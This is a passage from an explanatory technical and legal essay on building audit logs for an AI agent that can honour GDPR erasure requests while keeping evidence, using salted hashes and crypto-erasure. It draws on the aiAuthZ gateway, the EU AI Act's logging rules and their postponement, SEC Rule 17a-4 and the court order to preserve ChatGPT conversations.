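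Suppose patient 4071 asks the company to erase everything it holds about them. One log entry, which includes their creatinine values, shows that the company read their results for a research project the hospital never allowed. Deleting the entry would destroy the evidence of this misconduct, but keeping it intact would leave the values on the company's disks. A good design would let the company erase the values while keeping the evidence that it read them.

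### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The organisation can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

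Both exceptions could cover a log of who read a patient's records, but only the parts that are necessary. To show that the company read the results for research, an auditor needs the patient number, the time and the purpose, but not the creatinine values. The company could therefore probably keep most of the entry but would have to erase the values.

### Hashes and secret random values

A log that contains only hashes has less to erase, but anyone can recover predictable data from its hash by hashing every possible value until one matches. If a company deletes a patient's birth date but leaves its hash in the log, a computer can find the date in a fraction of a second, because a century has only about 36,500 days.

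A secret random value prevents this. For each entry, the software generates a long random number *r* and logs

H(*r* ‖ birth date)

If *r* has 256 bits, someone guessing the date would also have to guess *r* from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The company stores *r* with the original date, outside the log. An auditor who receives both can recompute the hash and confirm the entry. To erase the date, the company deletes both, and nobody can then test a guess against the hash that remains.

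Each entry needs its own random number. If the company used the same one for all of them, entries with the same birth date would have the same hash, and a leak of *r* would expose them all.

The company can also hash each field of an entry separately, with a different random number for each, and compute the entry's hash from those field hashes. It can then erase the creatinine values and leave the time and purpose readable. An auditor can still verify the chain by using the surviving hash of the erased field to recompute the entry's hash.

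However, deleting *r* removes a way to settle disputes. If the hospital has its own copy of a blood result, it can check that copy against an ordinary hash years later, but it can't check it against an entry made with *r* once *r* is deleted. The company should therefore keep *r* until any open complaint about the entry is resolved.

### Destroying the key

Sometimes the log has to include the content, because an auditor may need to read exactly what the agent asked for. The company can encrypt each entry's content with a separate key and erase the content later by destroying that key, a method called crypto-erasure. The log's hashes still match because they cover the encrypted content, which doesn't change.

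This method also works on copies that the company can't easily delete. If last month's backup or a write-once disk contains the encrypted results, destroying the key makes them unreadable there too. The company doesn't have to find every copy of the results, as long as it knows where every copy of the key is.

The keys must be independent of each other. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives its keys from a master secret, so anyone who has that secret can recompute a deleted key. Destroying the master secret would also make every other entry unreadable.

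An outsider also can't tell whether the company has destroyed every copy of a key, since one may survive in a backup of the key store. And the encrypted content still exists, so a flaw found in the encryption method 30 years from now could make it readable. The company should therefore delete the encrypted content too where it can.

### One erasure in aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log from which the company can erase content without breaking the hash chain. The log is part of a gateway between users and an AI agent. The gateway checks who sent each instruction and whether that person may do what the agent is trying to do, and it adds a row to the hash chain for every decision.

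Each row's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, among other fields. The content is stored in separate encrypted columns outside the row's hash, so the company can empty those columns without changing any hash.

Suppose Dr Shah asked the agent to check patient 4071's creatinine, and the gateway allowed the agent to query the blood database. Simplified, the row might look like this before and after the patient's erasure request:

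| Part of the row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 5,121, follows row 5,120 | Unchanged |
| User | Dr Shah | Unchanged |
| Decision | Blood database: allowed | Unchanged |
| Hash of the content | 7be2… | Unchanged |
| Content, encrypted | Patient 4071, six creatinine results | Empty, marked as redacted |

The company first has to find the row by decrypting the rows and searching them, unless it keeps an index, because the patient number is in the encrypted content. It then empties the row's content columns and marks the row as redacted. The gateway records the redaction in a new row of the chain. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning finds that every hash still matches.

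The auditor can still confirm that the gateway allowed a query to the blood database for Dr Shah, and that someone later erased the details. The row no longer shows which patient the query was about. To prove that the agent read patient 4071's results, the auditor would need the hospital's own database log, which the hospital may have a stronger reason to keep.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the gateway deletes the encrypted content instead of destroying a key. One master key encrypts all the content, and the company still needs it for everyone else's rows. If a backup contains the deleted row, the master key can still decrypt it, so the company has to clear the backups as well. Destroying a separate key would have made that unnecessary.

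The remaining hash is another weakness. Kodathala describes no secret random value for it, so anyone with the log could probably work out the content of a standard database query by testing guesses against the hash.

Personal data can also end up in the part of the row that nobody can change. The gateway records a reason for each decision, and one of Kodathala's example reasons contains the full path of a blocked file. If a hospital named its files after patients, a blocked attempt to open one would put the patient's name in the chain permanently. The hospital could avoid this by using meaningless file numbers.

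The gateway also issues receipts as QR codes, which contain identifiers and a hash of the message. Kodathala designed them to stay readable after people forward, crop or screenshot them, so a receipt in a colleague's inbox will survive the erasure too.

The hospital would still need a witness for the chain, since the company controls the database. It would also need separate keys for its doctors, because the gateway holds users' signing keys and could have produced Dr Shah's signature itself.

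A dishonest company could also use erasure to hide misconduct. It could empty every row about its research project and claim that the patients had asked it to. The chain would record when each redaction happened, but not whether a patient had requested it. The hospital could require the company to attach a signed request to each redaction, and to keep intact any row that is part of an open investigation.

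### Personal data on blockchains

A company that puts personal data on a public blockchain can't make everyone else who holds a copy delete it. In guidelines published for consultation in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. An organisation can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not erasing data, because it chose the technology. If nobody planned for erasure, the organisation may have to delete the whole blockchain.

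The board prefers storing the personal data elsewhere and putting only something like a hash, made from the data and a secret random value, on the blockchain. Deleting the data and the secret then leaves a number that no longer identifies anyone.

Anchoring one top hash for a large batch of AI log entries seems fairly safe, because anyone trying to guess one patient's data from it would also need the hashes of the other entries. Publishing the plain hash of each blood result separately would be much harder to defend.

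### What the EU's AI Act requires

The GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data, while the AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs. The Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. The kidney program would probably count as high-risk if the hospital were in the EU.

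Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act covers the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the kidney example, the company would have to keep the logs stored on its servers, and the hospital those stored on its own. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

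The six-month minimum can conflict with a patient's right to erasure, and each law makes an exception for the other. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the minimum unless other laws provide otherwise, and mentions data protection law in particular. The GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure for data that an organisation is legally required to keep. A court or regulator may eventually have to decide which law comes first. Until then, a company can probably comply with both if it separates the content of its log entries from the record that they exist, so that it can erase the blood results and keep the rest.

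Logging only hashes presumably won't work for every system. Article 12 requires systems that identify people remotely to log who verified each match and the input data behind it, such as a picture of someone's face, so the operator would have to store some of the most sensitive data it handles.

### What Article 12 leaves open

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires no particular fields or format and doesn't mention tamper-evidence. A company could presumably comply by keeping an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approved every email.

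Some people who build signing tools for AI logs read more into the law. One of them accepts in the *Help Net Security* article that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. That seems too strong, since courts often rely on ordinary business records. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on one of the Commission's discussion sites, goes further and argues that the Act effectively requires records that a stranger can verify without trusting the operator. That would be a good rule, but it isn't in the text, so the hospital should put it in the contract.

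### New dates

The logging duties were due to begin for many high-risk systems in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them shortly before that. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The text of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives these dates:

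| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a system is on the market before the date set for it, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. If the kidney program went on sale in 2027 and stayed much the same, a private hospital might never have to keep its logs under the Act, while a public one might have until 2030 to start.

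### The unfinished standards

The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards matter because Article 12 is so general. If the EU formally adopts a standard for the Act, a company that follows that standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirement.

Two logging standards are in progress. They are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that was written with the AI Act in mind and refers to the international standard. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The European draft's page in a standards catalogue (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*) gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the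 first deadline.

The European draft would make retention depend on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the company would have to keep the logs until people can identify and attribute it. For a kidney program, this could mean keeping them for years, because lasting damage may not show up within six months.

The draft is less promising on tamper-evidence. Its clause on log protection and privacy is at most about a page long, according to the table of contents. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can establish.

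### An older rule for stockbrokers

Financial regulators have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires firms that trade securities for customers to keep many records for three or six years. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, which usually meant write-once storage.

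In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must include who made each change, where applicable, and allow the firm to re-create the original record.

The last requirement rules out crypto-erasure during the retention period. If a trader deletes a message, the firm must be able to recover it, so destroying the message's key would break the rule even if the firm's hash chain still verified. The SEC can require this because it wants the content of the messages, whereas the hospital mostly wants to know who read what.

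The SEC's rule is more specific than Article 12 about changes to a record, but it doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses, and the firm writes its own audit trail. The SEC relies instead on inspections and penalties, and requires a senior executive or an outside company to commit to giving it access to the records. The hospital has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, so it needs cryptographic evidence more than the SEC does.

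### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can also suspend deletion for people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. It claims, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. To show how often this happens, the newspaper needed users' conversations, but OpenAI normally removed conversations within 30 days of users deleting them.

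On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order applied to most ChatGPT users and to many companies that built products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

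OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. The dispute then moved to what the newspaper and other publishers could see. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations instead, but Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

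Both sides had a serious argument. If OpenAI had kept deleting conversations, it would have destroyed possible evidence against itself that the publishers couldn't get anywhere else. But a user who had asked ChatGPT about their kidney disease and then deleted the conversation had no part in the lawsuit, and Wang refused to let users who objected join the case. Removing names helps, but people often describe their lives in enough detail for acquaintances to recognise them.

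A narrower order might have met most of the publishers' needs. OpenAI could have preserved a random sample of the deleted conversations from the start, encrypted it, and given the key to someone appointed by the court. Even a few million conversations would have been enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. Hashes alone wouldn't have helped, because the publishers needed to read the text.

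The case also affects how companies should build crypto-erasure. Software that destroys keys on a fixed schedule could put a company in breach of such an order, so someone has to be able to pause it for particular records. The log also needs to record each pause, or the company could quietly keep data it had promised to erase.

The order didn't apply to business customers who had agreements under which OpenAI stored none of their requests or answers, so their users' conversations stayed private and the publishers got no evidence from them.
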